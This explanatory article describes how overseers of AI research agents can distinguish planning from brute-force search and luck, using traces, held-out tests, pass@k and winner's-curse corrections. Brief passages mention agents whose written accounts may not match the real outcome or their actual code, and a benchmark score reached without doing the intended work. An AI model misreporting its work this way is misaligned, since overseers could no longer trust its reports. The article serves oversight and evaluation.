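# Telling Planning from Brute-Force Search in AI Research Agents

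## Research agents and what an overseer can see

An AI research agent is a language model (a program trained to continue text) that uses tools in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running an experiment, searching documents or changing code, then carries it out, reads the result and chooses again. It can reach a good result by working out beforehand what a change will do, or by trying many changes until one scores well. The overseer is the person, team or program that judges the agent's work and decides how far to trust it. The overseer usually sees the result first and learns how the agent reached it later, if at all.

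Agents of this kind already do much of the research at the companies that build them. In September 2026 Anthropic published its own figures in a post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Soni, 2026), a Reuters report on the post, says that the company's model Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August. Claude worked fully autonomously in none of it, and about 30,000 agents were busy on the company's main internal platform at any one time. *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* (杨, 2026) explains that "leads" means the model does most of the work while people give high-level instructions and supervise; the share had been under 1% in February. People therefore have a great many results to judge. At OpenAI they still decide which ideas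 and results to pursue, according to the company's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026).

### The loop and its parts

Autoresearch, a project by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, is a small working example of a research agent. Karpathy (2026) gives an agent the training code of a small language model and lets it work overnight. The agent edits the code, trains the model for five minutes, checks whether the result improved, keeps or discards the change, and repeats. The human researcher edits only a file of plain-language instructions and wakes up to a log of experiments. At five minutes each, 100 experiments take eight hours and twenty minutes of training, which fits into one night. Belio (2026), in *Running Karpathy's autoresearch on Red Hat OpenShift AI*, reports a longer session of 198 experiments without human intervention.

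Something has to score each attempt, and that is the evaluator. It may be a test suite, a human grader or, most often in machine learning, a validation set: examples kept out of training, on which the agent can check each new version. An agent that checks a hundred versions against the same examples may end up with one that suits those examples and little else. For that reason careful evaluators keep a second set back. In the benchmark of Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, which has 18 machine-learning research tasks, the agent sees only validation scores while it works. When its budget runs out, the benchmark software takes the version with the best validation score and runs it once on a test set that the agent has never had access to. The final score is

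$$\hat{p} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{p_{\text{agent}} - p_{\text{baseline}}}{|p_{\text{best}} - p_{\text{worst}}|}\right)$$

where $p_{\text{agent}}$ is the test result of the agent's version, $p_{\text{baseline}}$ that of the untouched starting code, and the denominator the distance between the best and worst values the measure can take. If the measure is accuracy, which runs from 0 to 1, an agent that lifts it from 0.80 to 0.85 scores 0.05. An agent that lowers it to 0.70 scores 0, exactly as if it had changed nothing.

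The budget is the number of attempts, steps, hours or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) that the agent may use. The choice of unit can change which of two agents uses more of its budget. Zou and colleagues allow 100 steps and define a step as one execution of the validation command, even if the run crashes. Calls to the language model to generate ideas don't count. An agent could therefore weigh forty ideas in writing, run one of them and use one step, while an agent that ran all forty would use forty. Under a token budget, the first agent could use more than the second, because long deliberation takes many tokens and a short script that launches forty runs takes few.

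The scaffold is the software around the model that formats its prompts and runs its tools. Some scaffolds also impose a search procedure. Among the agents that Zou and colleagues compare, Autoresearch is greedy and keeps a change only if it immediately improves the validation score. The AI Scientist v1 generates a batch of research ideas at the start and pursues each one separately, so results from one idea don't influence the next. AIDE alternates between improving its best program so far and repairing programs that failed. An overseer who sees an orderly series of experiments therefore has to ask whether the order came from the model or the scaffold. If the scaffold contains the rule "return to the best version and vary it", the model deserves no credit for returning to the best version, though it may deserve some for the variation it picked.

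The last part is the trace, the ordered record of what the agent wrote, what it did and what came back. Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, a method for judging research agents from their records, write it as a sequence of steps $(s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_T)$ with

$$s_t = (a_t,\ o_t,\ m_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $o_t$ the observation it returned and $m_t$ the agent's reasoning notes. They also sort the steps by what they act on. Some steps act on the system under study and bring in new evidence, some only rearrange the agent's own files and tools, and some submit a final result. A trace of several hundred steps may contain only a few dozen experiments.

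### Two agents with the same score

Suppose two agents, A and B, each have 100 training runs to improve a small language model. They work in the same scaffold and start from the same code. The evaluator measures validation loss, the model's average error on text it has not trained on, so lower is better. The starting code produces a model with a loss of 2.00, and both agents report a loss of 1.90.

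Agent A wrote a script to try every combination of five learning rates (how far each training step moves the model), four batch sizes (how many examples go into each step) and five levels of dropout (randomly switching off part of the network during training). The 100 combinations used the whole budget. The best, on run 71, kept the original learning rate and batch size and set dropout to 0.2.

Agent B began with the log of the starting code. The error on the training text kept falling to the end, while the error on the validation text fell at first and then rose. B wrote in its notes that it suspected overfitting, which means that the model was memorising its training examples instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. It predicted that dropout would raise the training error and lower the validation error if the model was overfitting, but would raise both if the model was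 too small for its data. B ran the test with dropout at 0.2, and the training error rose while the validation error fell, as it had predicted for overfitting. It then tried 0.1 and 0.3, found them slightly worse, and stopped with 97 runs unused.

A and B have now submitted the same file. The evaluator's only input is that file, so it must return the same score for both, give or take the random variation between training runs. A better evaluator would not help distinguish them. A larger or more carefully guarded test set can expose a gain that exists only on the validation examples, but here the gain is real in both cases. Most pairs of agents would submit files that differ somewhat, but the same difficulty would remain, because a score measures the submitted file and not how the agent arrived at it.

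Planning is no easier to tell from brute-force search when the agents fail. If neither agent had found an improvement, the formula above would have given both a zero. Shi and colleagues point out that an agent that goes hours without progress may be methodically ruling out dead ends or thrashing aimlessly. They also mention a high score of doubtful origin on a task in RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems. The task asks the agent to predict from small training runs how a model will perform with a larger computing budget, but the high-scoring agent made its prediction without training models at different scales.

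If the overseer only wants a better small language model, none of this matters much: the file works, whoever found it and however. It starts to matter when the overseer has to decide what to give the agent next, because one may argue that B's way of working would carry over to an unfamiliar problem better than A's. (The exact meanings of "planning" and "search" need some care, and A and B are deliberately clear cases of each.)

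### What an overseer may have to go on

Some overseers can see much more than others. Someone reading a company's announcement may see only one number, while a team inside the company that built the model may be able to see everything down to the network's individual calculations.

An overseer starts with the score, but even the score's source needs checking. An engineering post by Anthropic distinguishes the outcome of a task from the agent's account of it. An agent may end by writing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. For A and B, the equivalent check is to train the submitted file again and measure the loss independently.

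The number of attempts is very informative in this example, since A used 100 runs and B used three, but it will often be less so. If A's script had happened to start with dropout at 0.2 and A had stopped at the first good result, its count would have been as low as B's. B could have used its 97 leftover runs to repeat its result with different random seeds, which would have been good practice and would have raised its count to match A's. The count also leaves out attempts that nobody reports. If a developer runs the same agent on ten evenings and shows only the best log, the agent has used a thousand runs, but the log will show a hundred.

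The actions give more detail, showing every edit and command and the order and results of the runs. An overseer can see A's three nested loops from these alone. Zou and colleagues compute a dozen measures of how a run went, including the step at which the agent first beat the starting code, the farthest its code moved from that starting point, and the share of the gain that came in the second half of the budget. But a command looks the same whatever led to it. Both A and B ran dropout at 0.2, A as number 71 of a grid and B to test an idea. Shi and colleagues make the general point that actions and observations alone cannot distinguish a principled hypothesis test from a random sweep of parameters.

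The difference between them is in the written reasoning, if there is any. B's notes contain a prediction that could have failed, recorded before the run that tested it. The order matters because an agent can easily explain a result once it has seen it. It also matters who keeps the record. As long as the scaffold writes each step as it happens, the agent cannot go back and insert a forecast, and Shi and colleagues rely on this when they tie every statement to the step where it first appeared. They are just as wary of reading the reasoning on its own, since an agent could describe good hypotheses while running broken or uninformative code. The records of some models omit the reasoning, and even when it is present, it may not have determined the action.

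An overseer with access to the agent as well as its record can run experiments. The simplest is to run the agent again from the start with the same budget and see whether the gain comes back. A more informative experiment is to give both agents ten times as much training text, so that the model no longer overfits. A's script would go through the same 100 combinations. If B's choice depended on what it read in the log, B should now leave dropout alone and look for another cause. The overseer could also cut the budget from 100 runs to five, which would hurt A's method badly and B's hardly at all. These experiments can be slow. With five-minute runs, each repetition takes A another night. A single validation run in FML-bench may take up to 40 minutes, which makes 100 steps last almost three days, and few overseers will repeat that twenty times to get a reliable estimate of how often a result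 recurs.

Finally, an overseer might examine the model's internal activity, the numbers the network computes to produce each word. Researchers with a copy of the model can record these numbers and look for signs that the network represents a later step before it has written anything about it. In principle, this could show whether B's stated prediction had anything to do with its choice. It requires access to the model's internals, which an outside overseer of a commercial model normally lacks, and methods for interpreting the numbers, which are themselves a subject of research.

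### Tasks outside the agent's experience

A task is out of distribution for an agent when it differs in kind from the tasks on which its developers trained or tested it. Suppose all of those tasks asked for a more accurate image classifier, a program that sorts photographs into categories. The same request for a new collection of photographs is still in distribution, even if the pictures are blurred and the categories are hard to tell apart. A request to find out why a speech recogniser fails on speakers from one region is out of distribution, because the data are audio, the errors have different causes, and the person wants an explanation, for which no validation score exists.

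A task's familiarity doesn't determine its difficulty. The agent may fail on the blurred photographs, and the speech problem may turn out to have a simple answer. There is also no sharp line between familiar and unfamiliar tasks, since a task can have new data and a familiar method, or the reverse. The speech problem would be less unfamiliar to an agent that had often explained a classifier's mistakes. An overseer seldom has a full list of what a model trained on, and so has to judge how unfamiliar a task is without one. This complicates the case of A and B, because dropout is the textbook remedy for overfitting, and B may have seen the two together many thousands of times in its training text.

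## What planning, exhaustive search and luck each mean

AI researchers often treat "planning" and "search" as two names for the same thing. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, do so in their overview of the field, and with good reason. A planner usually goes through a number of possible actions, works out where each would lead, and picks the best. If an overseer asks whether agent B planned or searched, the answer may be "both". Four narrower questions are more useful:

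- Do the trials take place in the world, or in a model of it before the agent acts?
- Do predictions decide which candidates the agent tries, and in what order?
- Do the results change what it tries next?
- Would the success recur?

Planning means predicting the consequences of possible actions and choosing among them based on those predictions. Brute-force search means trying many candidates, with little prediction of which will work, and keeping the best. It is exhaustive when the agent tries every candidate. Luck is success that the same method would rarely repeat with the same budget.

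Luck is separate from planning and exhaustive search because it concerns only whether the success would recur. A careful plan may still depend on a guess that happened to be right. An exhaustive search will find the same winner every time if the candidates and the evaluator's scores stay the same.

### Planning as search in a model

In the standard mathematical description, an agent in a state $s$ (say, the current version of its code) takes an action $a$ (an edit), which leads to a new state $s'$ and brings a reward $r$ (the resulting fall in validation loss). Moerland and colleagues define a model as a kind of access to these consequences that lets the agent look up what any action would do in any state, in any order. When the agent acts in the world, each action has to start from the state that the last one produced. With a model, it can return to the same starting point repeatedly, as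 people do when they think through several options.

The possibilities form a tree. The current state is its root, each available action is a branch, and each branch divides again at the next step. Lookahead depth is the number of steps the planner follows before it chooses, and search breadth is the number of alternative next actions it considers. The simplest methods go through the tree in a fixed order. Breadth-first search looks at every one-step possibility before any two-step possibility, while depth-first search follows one line to its end before starting another. Most planning algorithms instead extend whichever branch looks most promising so far. A*, an algorithm from 1968, ranks each unfinished route $n$ by

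$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the cost of the route so far and $h(n)$ an optimistic estimate of the cost still to come. Monte Carlo tree search, which had early success in the game of Go, samples possible continuations of each branch and takes their average result as its estimate. Cognitive scientists use the same picture for people. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, call tree search the primary computational framework for modelling human planning.

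To choose, the planner adds up the predicted rewards along each line. If later rewards count as much as immediate ones, and the agent always continues with its best option, the value of an action is

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over possible outcomes. Suppose an agent has two steps left. It predicts that a new learning rate would lower the loss by 0.02 at once and that the best step after that would lower it by another 0.01, which makes 0.03. A larger network would raise the loss by 0.01 at first, because the old settings don't suit it, but adjusting them would then lower the loss by 0.06, which makes 0.05. An agent that looks one step ahead chooses the learning rate, and one that looks two steps ahead chooses the larger network. Both have planned, since a prediction determined the choice each time. Either may turn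 out to be wrong about the network.

Planning doesn't have to involve a search, though. An agent that knows a formula relating a network's size to its best learning rate can calculate the rate without comparing alternatives, and a prediction still determines its choice.

In a research agent, the model of the world is mostly what the language model has learned from text, and the trials are passages of written reasoning. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of agentic reasoning, write the agent's behaviour as a product of two probabilities:

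$$\pi(z_t, a_t \mid h_t) = \pi_{\text{reason}}(z_t \mid h_t)\cdot \pi_{\text{exec}}(a_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

Given the history $h_t$, the agent first produces a thought $z_t$ and then an action $a_t$, which can depend on both but doesn't have to depend on the thought. Some agents write a single line of thought and act on it. Others branch into several partial thoughts, score them and continue the best, which is again tree search. If the agent would have taken the same action whatever it wrote, its written deliberation was not planning in the sense defined above. Chen and colleagues found something close to this in a board game, where language models wrote out later moves that had little influence on the moves they chose.

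### Trials in the world

The same procedure can be planning or brute force, depending on whether it tries the options in predictions or in real experiments. Agent A's three nested loops were brute force because they trained a small language model for each of 100 combinations. If A had instead used the loops to predict each combination's loss with a formula, and then trained only the one with the lowest prediction, the loops would have been planning, though poor planning if the formula was bad.

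A research agent can restore any earlier version of its code and run it again, so the training runs themselves would count as a model if we read Moerland and colleagues' definition literally. I would decide what counts as the world here by what the task asks for.

A trial takes place in the world if the real evaluator scores it and it counts against the budget, and in a model if a prediction stands in for the result. The goal for A and B was a small language model, so their five-minute runs were trials in the world. The same runs would be trials in a model for a team that used them to predict how best to train a very large model.

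A search can be orderly and still involve little prediction. Psychologists who describe creative thought as trial and error make the same distinction. In Dean Simonton's definition, quoted in *Evolution, creativity, intelligence, and madness*, ideas are blind when their probabilities are "decoupled from their utilities", and they need not be random. A's grid was orderly but blind in this sense, because run 71's position depended on how A had nested the loops, not on whether A expected it to do well. A blind search depends on the volume and variety of its trials, a rule Donald Campbell stated in 1960, according to *The structure of creative cognition in the human brain*.

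Guided search tries candidates in an order suggested by cues or past results, without necessarily looking more than one step ahead. A cue can be as slight as the wording of a link. Greedy search keeps only immediate improvements, as Autoresearch does. It needs no predictions, but each change it keeps becomes the starting point for the next. In the example above, a greedy agent would train the larger network, see the loss rise by 0.01 and go back to the small one.

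*A Neurocognitive Framework for Human Creative Thought* (Dietrich and Haider, 2017) describes the same limitation in biological evolution, where every intermediate form has to be viable. People can think their way through intermediate stages that would fail if built. But a thought trial has no real evaluator, so whoever runs it has to predict the outcome and estimate how good it would be, often in unexplored territory.

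### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) divides optimisation processes into two clusters. A selection process can produce any candidate, get a score for it and try again. One trial doesn't affect the quality of another, and only the final output matters. A control process gets only one attempt, and every decision affects which options remain. A heat-seeking missile, for example, uses its sensors to adjust its course but can't return to the launcher and try again.

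The distinction between selection and control is not the same as the one between brute force and planning, though they look similar. A thermostat controls a room's temperature by a fixed rule, without planning. A planner often uses selection. It generates candidate plans in its model, scores them and keeps the best, then has one chance to carry it out. Demski considers this the best way we know to build a powerful controller, and adds that the search can do only as well as its model allows. A clever search also partly resembles control, because it can't get an evaluation back once it has used it.

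Choosing candidates carefully matters more when each one takes more time or compute to evaluate. An agent that can check every candidate quickly doesn't need to choose well, but if it has the resources for only one check, its success depends on picking the right candidate. An overseer should therefore expect both good and poor agents to use more brute force when runs take little time and compute.

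Demski tries several ways to define the line between selection and control exactly. Perfect feedback can't define selection, because a search through chess positions relies on rough estimates, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. Saying that only the end result matters in selection works better, but it doesn't fit natural selection well. Demski finally considers that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system, and admits to still being somewhat confused. Both analyses apply to research agents, which can discard a failed run, as in selection, but can't recover the budget it used, as in control.

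### Luck and what to hold fixed

According to Duncan Pritchard's influential account, a success is lucky if it could easily not have happened under the same relevant initial conditions. A lottery win is the standard example, because the player would have lost if a few balls had fallen slightly differently. Hill (2020) objects in *On luck and modality* that whether a success counts as lucky depends on which conditions are held fixed, and that the account gives no principled way to choose them. In one of Hill's examples, borrowed from Jennifer Lackey, a man digs a hole for a rose bush and finds treasure. The woman who buried it had also wanted a spot where roses would grow, and the island's northwest corner had only one such spot. The man was bound to find the treasure if all this is held fixed, but he was very lucky if her taste in flowers could easily have been different.

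For research agents, the definition above fixes the method and the budget and lets everything else vary as it would if the agent ran again. "Method" can be read narrowly or broadly. If A's method is this particular grid, success is practically certain, because the grid contains the winning setting. If the method is whatever A does when given this task, A might write a grid without dropout another time and find nothing. An overseer deciding what to give A next should usually take the broad reading, since A will have to write a new script. Whether a result counts as luck also depends on the budget. If A's script had happened to try the winning setting first, finding it on the first run would have been luck, but finding it within 100 runs would not.

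This definition of luck is stricter than ordinary usage. Hill counts a man who survives Russian roulette as lucky, although his chance of surviving was five in six. An agent that succeeds five times in six is not lucky by the definition used here. Estimating an agent's success rate takes repeated runs.

A solution that isn't good can also get a high score by luck. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) examined automated searches for better scaffolds, which here are programs that arrange several calls to a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, from 2025) to solve competition mathematics. Each candidate's score came from a small set of questions and varied a good deal by chance, so the searches tended to keep candidates with inflated scores. The winners' accuracy fell by more than 10% between the 2024 competition, which the searches had used to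 select them, and the 2025 one. The accuracy of a majority vote over repeated answers fell by only about 5%, which suggests that harder questions explain only part of the drop. When Gideoni and colleagues evaluated the winners ten times, even their 2024 scores were lower than before. Checking whether a solution is good therefore requires running the evaluator again on the same file, because running the agent again tests whether it would find that solution again.

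### Hard cases

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports that the machine examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches, or about 23 billion in three minutes. Chess Programming Wiki's *Type B Strategy* traces the terms for such searches to Claude Shannon, who in 1949 contrasted a brute-force "Type A" search with a "Type B" search that follows only plausible moves. Deep Blue combined the two. It followed every line to a depth of about twelve single moves, to guard against simple errors, and followed selected lines further. It did this in a model, where the rules of chess fixed the consequences of every move and a function with over 8,000 features estimated which side stood better. It then made one move on the board, which it couldn't take back. Deep Blue therefore planned,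 using a search that was partly exhaustive. The verdict would be different for a move copied from a stored grandmaster game, or if IBM had let the machine play a hundred matches and published only the one it won.

An agent that reproduces a memorised solution neither plans nor searches, because it predicts nothing and tries nothing, in the world or in a model. Its success isn't luck either, since it will recur. This is easy to mistake for planning because the agent gets a good answer at the first attempt. Dates can help distinguish the two. Gideoni and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 models on problems that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, had worked on. The models' knowledge ended several months before AlphaEvolve came out, so they couldn't have copied its answers, though they could have adapted an older method. Chen and colleagues chose an uncommon board game for a similar reason,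 since models may have memorised a great deal of chess and Go. An overseer can also change the task so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. If the agent still gives that answer, it was reciting. But an agent that recalls a general rule, such as what dropout does, and uses it to predict what will happen to the network in front of it is planning with learned knowledge, as people mostly do.

Suppose a chemist has 10,000 compounds and tests every one for its ability to block an enzyme. This is an exhaustive search, even if the chemist chose it for a good reason, such as believing that nobody can predict which compound will work. The results don't affect what the chemist tests next. Finding the winner isn't luck, because the same compounds and the same reliable test would produce the same winner, though it may have been luck that the collection contained one at all. If the chemist began to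 test close relatives of the first successes before anything else, the search would become guided. Malladi, an economist who models discovery as a combination of search and learning, gives the example of a pharmaceutical company that experiments with doses of a drug to find the best. If 10 milligrams does too little and 40 causes harm, a sensible experimenter tries 20 or 30 next. The record of the test order is useful evidence, because an order that was fixed in advance and never changed points to brute force.

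Code evolution is harder to classify. A language model proposes programs, an evaluator runs and scores them, and the model receives some of the earlier ones as material for new proposals. The trials take place in the world, but this is guided search, because the model has learned what workable programs look like and the results influence what it proposes next. To test how much the results contribute, Gideoni and colleagues compared methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 for each method on each problem. Their simplest method asked Gemini 2.5 for programs independently of one another and kept the best. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate evolutionary system, on four problems. Another simple method, which showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. In these experiments, elaborate use of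 past results added little.

Some of the foresight came from people, through the prompt. One problem was to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve reached the same high value in all three runs when the prompt contained expert hints, and in one of three when it contained little expert knowledge. Six runs are few, but they are a reason to read the prompt before crediting the agent with foresight. The case for planning would be stronger if the model predicted which of its proposals would score well and sent only those to the evaluator. An overseer could test whether the results guide the model at all by feeding it false scores and seeing whether its proposals get worse.

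Finally, an agent may plan to run a sweep, which means trying a range of settings in turn. Suppose it writes that the settings interact in ways it can't foresee and that 100 runs will fit into the night. It has planned how to use its budget but is searching for the settings by brute force, so an overseer has to say which choice each description refers to. The agent deserves credit for deciding to sweep, but not for foreseeing the winning combination. Cutting the budget to five runs would help to check whether the agent based its decision on this calculation. If it still starts working through the whole grid, it probably didn't. If the scaffold or the instructions called for a sweep, the plan didn't come from the agent.

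### Whether the difference is only one of degree

One can object that every search involves some prediction. Even A left out absurd values, such as a dropout rate of 0.99, and B's forecast could have been wrong. Dietrich and Haider describe human creativity as partially sighted, between blind variation and full foresight, and the same surely holds for research agents. On this view, "planning" and "brute force" name the two ends of a spectrum, and arguing about where an agent belongs on it is a waste of time.

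The objection is right that there are degrees, but several different things vary by degree. Deep Blue relied heavily on prediction and also examined billions of candidates, while the chemist predicts almost nothing and gets a result that anyone can repeat. A single scale can't describe both cases. An overseer can still answer each question separately, often with a number. For example, the overseer can measure prediction by asking an agent to rank twenty candidates before it runs any of them, then comparing the ranking with the scores. If the ranking is no better than chance, the agent was searching blindly among those candidates, whatever it wrote about them. The questions aren't fully independent, since an agent that learns from results will usually predict better afterwards, and deciding how much prediction counts as "little" is still a matter of judgement.

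Agent A actually ran all of its trials. Its loops set their order, no result changed what came next, and running the same grid again would find the same setting. Taking the grid as given, this was an exhaustive search of 100 combinations, and its success did not depend on luck. Agent B wrote down a prediction before its first run, and a different result could have changed what it did next. This is planning with a one-step lookahead. B's runs at dropout 0.1 and 0.3 were a small guided search around a setting that had already worked. Calling B's approach planning assumes that it chose a dropout of 0.2 because of what it read in the log. If it would have chosen 0.2 whatever the log contained, it was repeating a memorised remedy.

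## How much success repeated attempts can explain

Agent A found a good setting without predicting anything, because its grid contained one and its budget covered the whole grid. Most research tasks allow far more changes than any budget covers, so trying changes blindly succeeds only some of the time. An overseer who can work out how often it succeeds will know how much of a result can be explained without foresight.

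### The chance of at least one success

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happens in the others. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, two attempts both fail with probability $(1-p)^2$, and $k$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If an agent succeeds in 2% of its attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. It needs only 35 attempts for an even chance. An overseer who sees only the successful attempt could easily mistake this agent for a good one.

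Researchers call this probability pass@k when each attempt either passes or fails a test. They could measure it by making $k$ attempts at each problem and checking whether any passed, but the answer would vary a lot by chance. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead made $n = 200$ attempts at each problem, counted the number $c$ that passed, and calculated

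$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

before averaging over the problems. Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick $k$ attempts out of $n$, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ is the number of those picks that contain only failures. With ten attempts, two passes and $k = 5$, there are 252 possible picks, of which 56 contain only failures, so the estimate is 78%.

Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into the simpler formula would give 67%. Its estimates are too low on average, because underestimating $p$ raises $(1-p)^k$ by more than overestimating $p$ by the same amount lowers it. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased estimate of pass@k exists with fewer than $k$ attempts, so ten attempts can't give an unbiased estimate of pass@100.

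### When attempts are not independent

These calculations assume that attempts don't influence one another and have the same chance of success. Running twenty tests on one program is still one attempt, and *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against violating these assumptions by entering the number of test cases as $n$.

Differences in difficulty between problems are harder to notice. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct repeated attempts at real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. The model solved 15.9% of them with one attempt, 29.6% with five and 56% with 250. If every problem had offered the same 15.9% chance, five attempts would have solved 58% and 250 would have solved practically all. Some problems were easy for this model and others almost out of its reach, so many of the extra attempts had little chance of succeeding.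 The model is long out of date, but it is possible to make the same mistake of assuming equal chances with any newer one.

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, for a given average success rate, variation between tasks can only lower the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. Let $\theta$ be the success rate on a particular task and $s$ its average over all tasks. The chance that $n$ attempts all fail is the average of $(1-\theta)^n$, which by Jensen's inequality is at least $(1-s)^n$ because the function is convex. For example, if an agent succeeds in 4% of attempts on half its tasks and never on the rest, its average is 2%, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 49%, compared with 87% if the rate were 2% on every task. The same can happen within one task if an agent misreads the instructions at the start of a session and carries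 the mistake through every attempt.

The upper limit doesn't apply if the agent avoids repeating itself or learns from its results. If A had drawn 100 settings at random from its grid, with repeats allowed, it would have had a 63% chance of finding the best one. Because A never repeated a setting, it was certain to find the best one.

Correlated attempts also make a success rate harder to estimate. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts at the same task, then $n$ attempts at that task are worth only

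$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.1$, 100 attempts at one task are worth about nine, while ten attempts at each of ten tasks are worth about 53. An overseer who wants to know how well an agent does on a whole class of tasks should therefore spread the attempts out.

Finally, a success among many attempts is useful only if something can identify it. Brown and colleagues also had Llama-3-8B-Instruct attempt each competition mathematics problem 10,000 times. At least one attempt was correct for 98.4% of the problems, but a majority vote or a trained scoring model chose a correct answer for at most 41.4%. Research agents usually have an evaluator to choose among attempts, but its scores also contain errors.

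### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose an agent makes 100 changes, none of which has any effect. The scores will still differ, because training involves random choices. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of the 100 will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The figure is about 1.0 for four changes, 1.8 for 16, and 3.2 for 1,000.

In the example of A and B, the loss fell from 2.00 to 1.90. If repeated training of the same code gave losses with a standard deviation of 0.01, chance could account for about 0.025 of A's gain. With a standard deviation of 0.04, chance could account for the whole gain, so an agent that honestly reports its best score may be reporting an improvement that doesn't exist.

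In practice some changes do help, and the winner is partly good and partly lucky. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out the shares. If the true quality of the candidates varies with standard deviation $s$ and their separate measurement errors with standard deviation $e$, the winner's real lead over the average candidate is, on average, a fraction

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

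of its apparent lead. If the errors vary twice as much as the true quality, only a fifth of the lead is real.

Hu and Tang tested this on small Qwen2.5 models from 2024 that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the software kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were real improvements. When the software used 16 test questions to choose what to keep, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on questions not used in the process. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

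The obvious remedy is to score the result on fresh test data. Hu and Tang found that scoring both the starting instruction and the final one on 64 new questions removed the average bias. A single estimate of the gain was still off by about six points because the test was small. The remedy also works only if the new questions aren't used to select the final instruction.

Testing a network on fresh data won't show whether it benefited from a lucky random start, so the overseer has to train it again to find out. To save compute, Gideoni and colleagues suggest evaluating every candidate roughly, then re-evaluating the best fifth with more repetitions. They estimate that this takes half as much compute as evaluating every candidate thoroughly.

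Rerunning the whole agent to see how often it finds a good solution can help even if the overseer has time for only five runs. An agent that succeeds 2% of the time has a 10% chance of at least one success in five runs, compared with 97% for an agent that succeeds half the time.

The overseer also needs a count of all attempts, including crashes, abandoned sessions and runs by other agents on the same problem. This count is the $k$ in the formula, and without it the overseer can't calculate how far the best score should exceed the average by chance. Testing a solution on fresh data can show that it is good even without this count, but not how many attempts failed before it.

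### Measuring a result in bits

Pass@k requires a success rate, which an overseer may not have for a difficult problem that an agent has solved once. An alternative is to ask how rare such a good solution is. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposes taking the fraction $q$ of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, and calculating

$$\log_2\frac{1}{q}$$

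The result is in bits, and each extra bit means the outcome is twice as rare. A one-in-a-million solution scores about 20 bits.

Blind trying supplies some of these bits. The best of $k$ random draws typically falls around the top $1/k$ of all outcomes, so $k$ blind tries supply about $\log_2 k$ bits, and a thousand tries supply about ten. If an agent finds a one-in-a-million solution (about 20 bits) in a thousand attempts, about ten bits remain to be explained. Blind trying would have succeeded in about one in a thousand such searches. For a better than even chance, each of the agent's proposals would need to be about a thousand times (about $2^{10}$) as likely as a random one to be this good.

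Those ten bits needn't come from planning. The agent may remember a similar solution, the prompt may contain a strong hint, or the agent may have learned from its earlier results. Someone guessing a number between one and a million needs at most 20 guesses if told "higher" or "lower" after each one, although 20 blind guesses supply only about four bits.

Identifying the best of A's 100 settings takes 6.6 bits of information. A's 100 runs are enough to explain all 6.6 bits. B found the same setting on its first run, so unless it was lucky, the information must have come from how it chose the setting. B could have used what it read in the log or relied on memory.

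Yudkowsky's measure on its own would rate A and B equally because it ignores the number of trials, as one reader objected in a comment under *Measuring Optimization Power*. Subtracting $\log_2 k$ corrects for this, but the result still depends on what counts as a random draw. The later post *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes this dependence explicit by specifying a "default distribution". Adding another 900 absurd settings to A's grid would have raised the score for B's choice to ten bits without making B any cleverer.

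Another comment under Yudkowsky's post compares the measure to a common misuse of statistics. To infer an optimiser from an outcome, one has to ask how likely the outcome is with an optimiser as well as how unlikely it is without one. If a good planner would nearly always find a 20-bit solution, a 10-bit solution is evidence against good planning, even if random draws would rarely match it.

### Comparisons at equal budget

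Nobody can list every possible edit to a program, so researchers usually estimate what blind trying would achieve by running a random method with the same budget as the agent. They then compare its results with the agent's.

In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, Li (2026) had two agents, based on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, design networks that recognise collisions in dashcam videos. The agents chose from 108,000 combinations of components and training settings. The score was average precision, which reaches 1 when the network ranks every video with a collision above every video without one. After 50 trials, the agents' best score was 0.985, against 0.965 for random search. After 100 trials, the agents' best score was still 0.985, while random search had reached 0.975.

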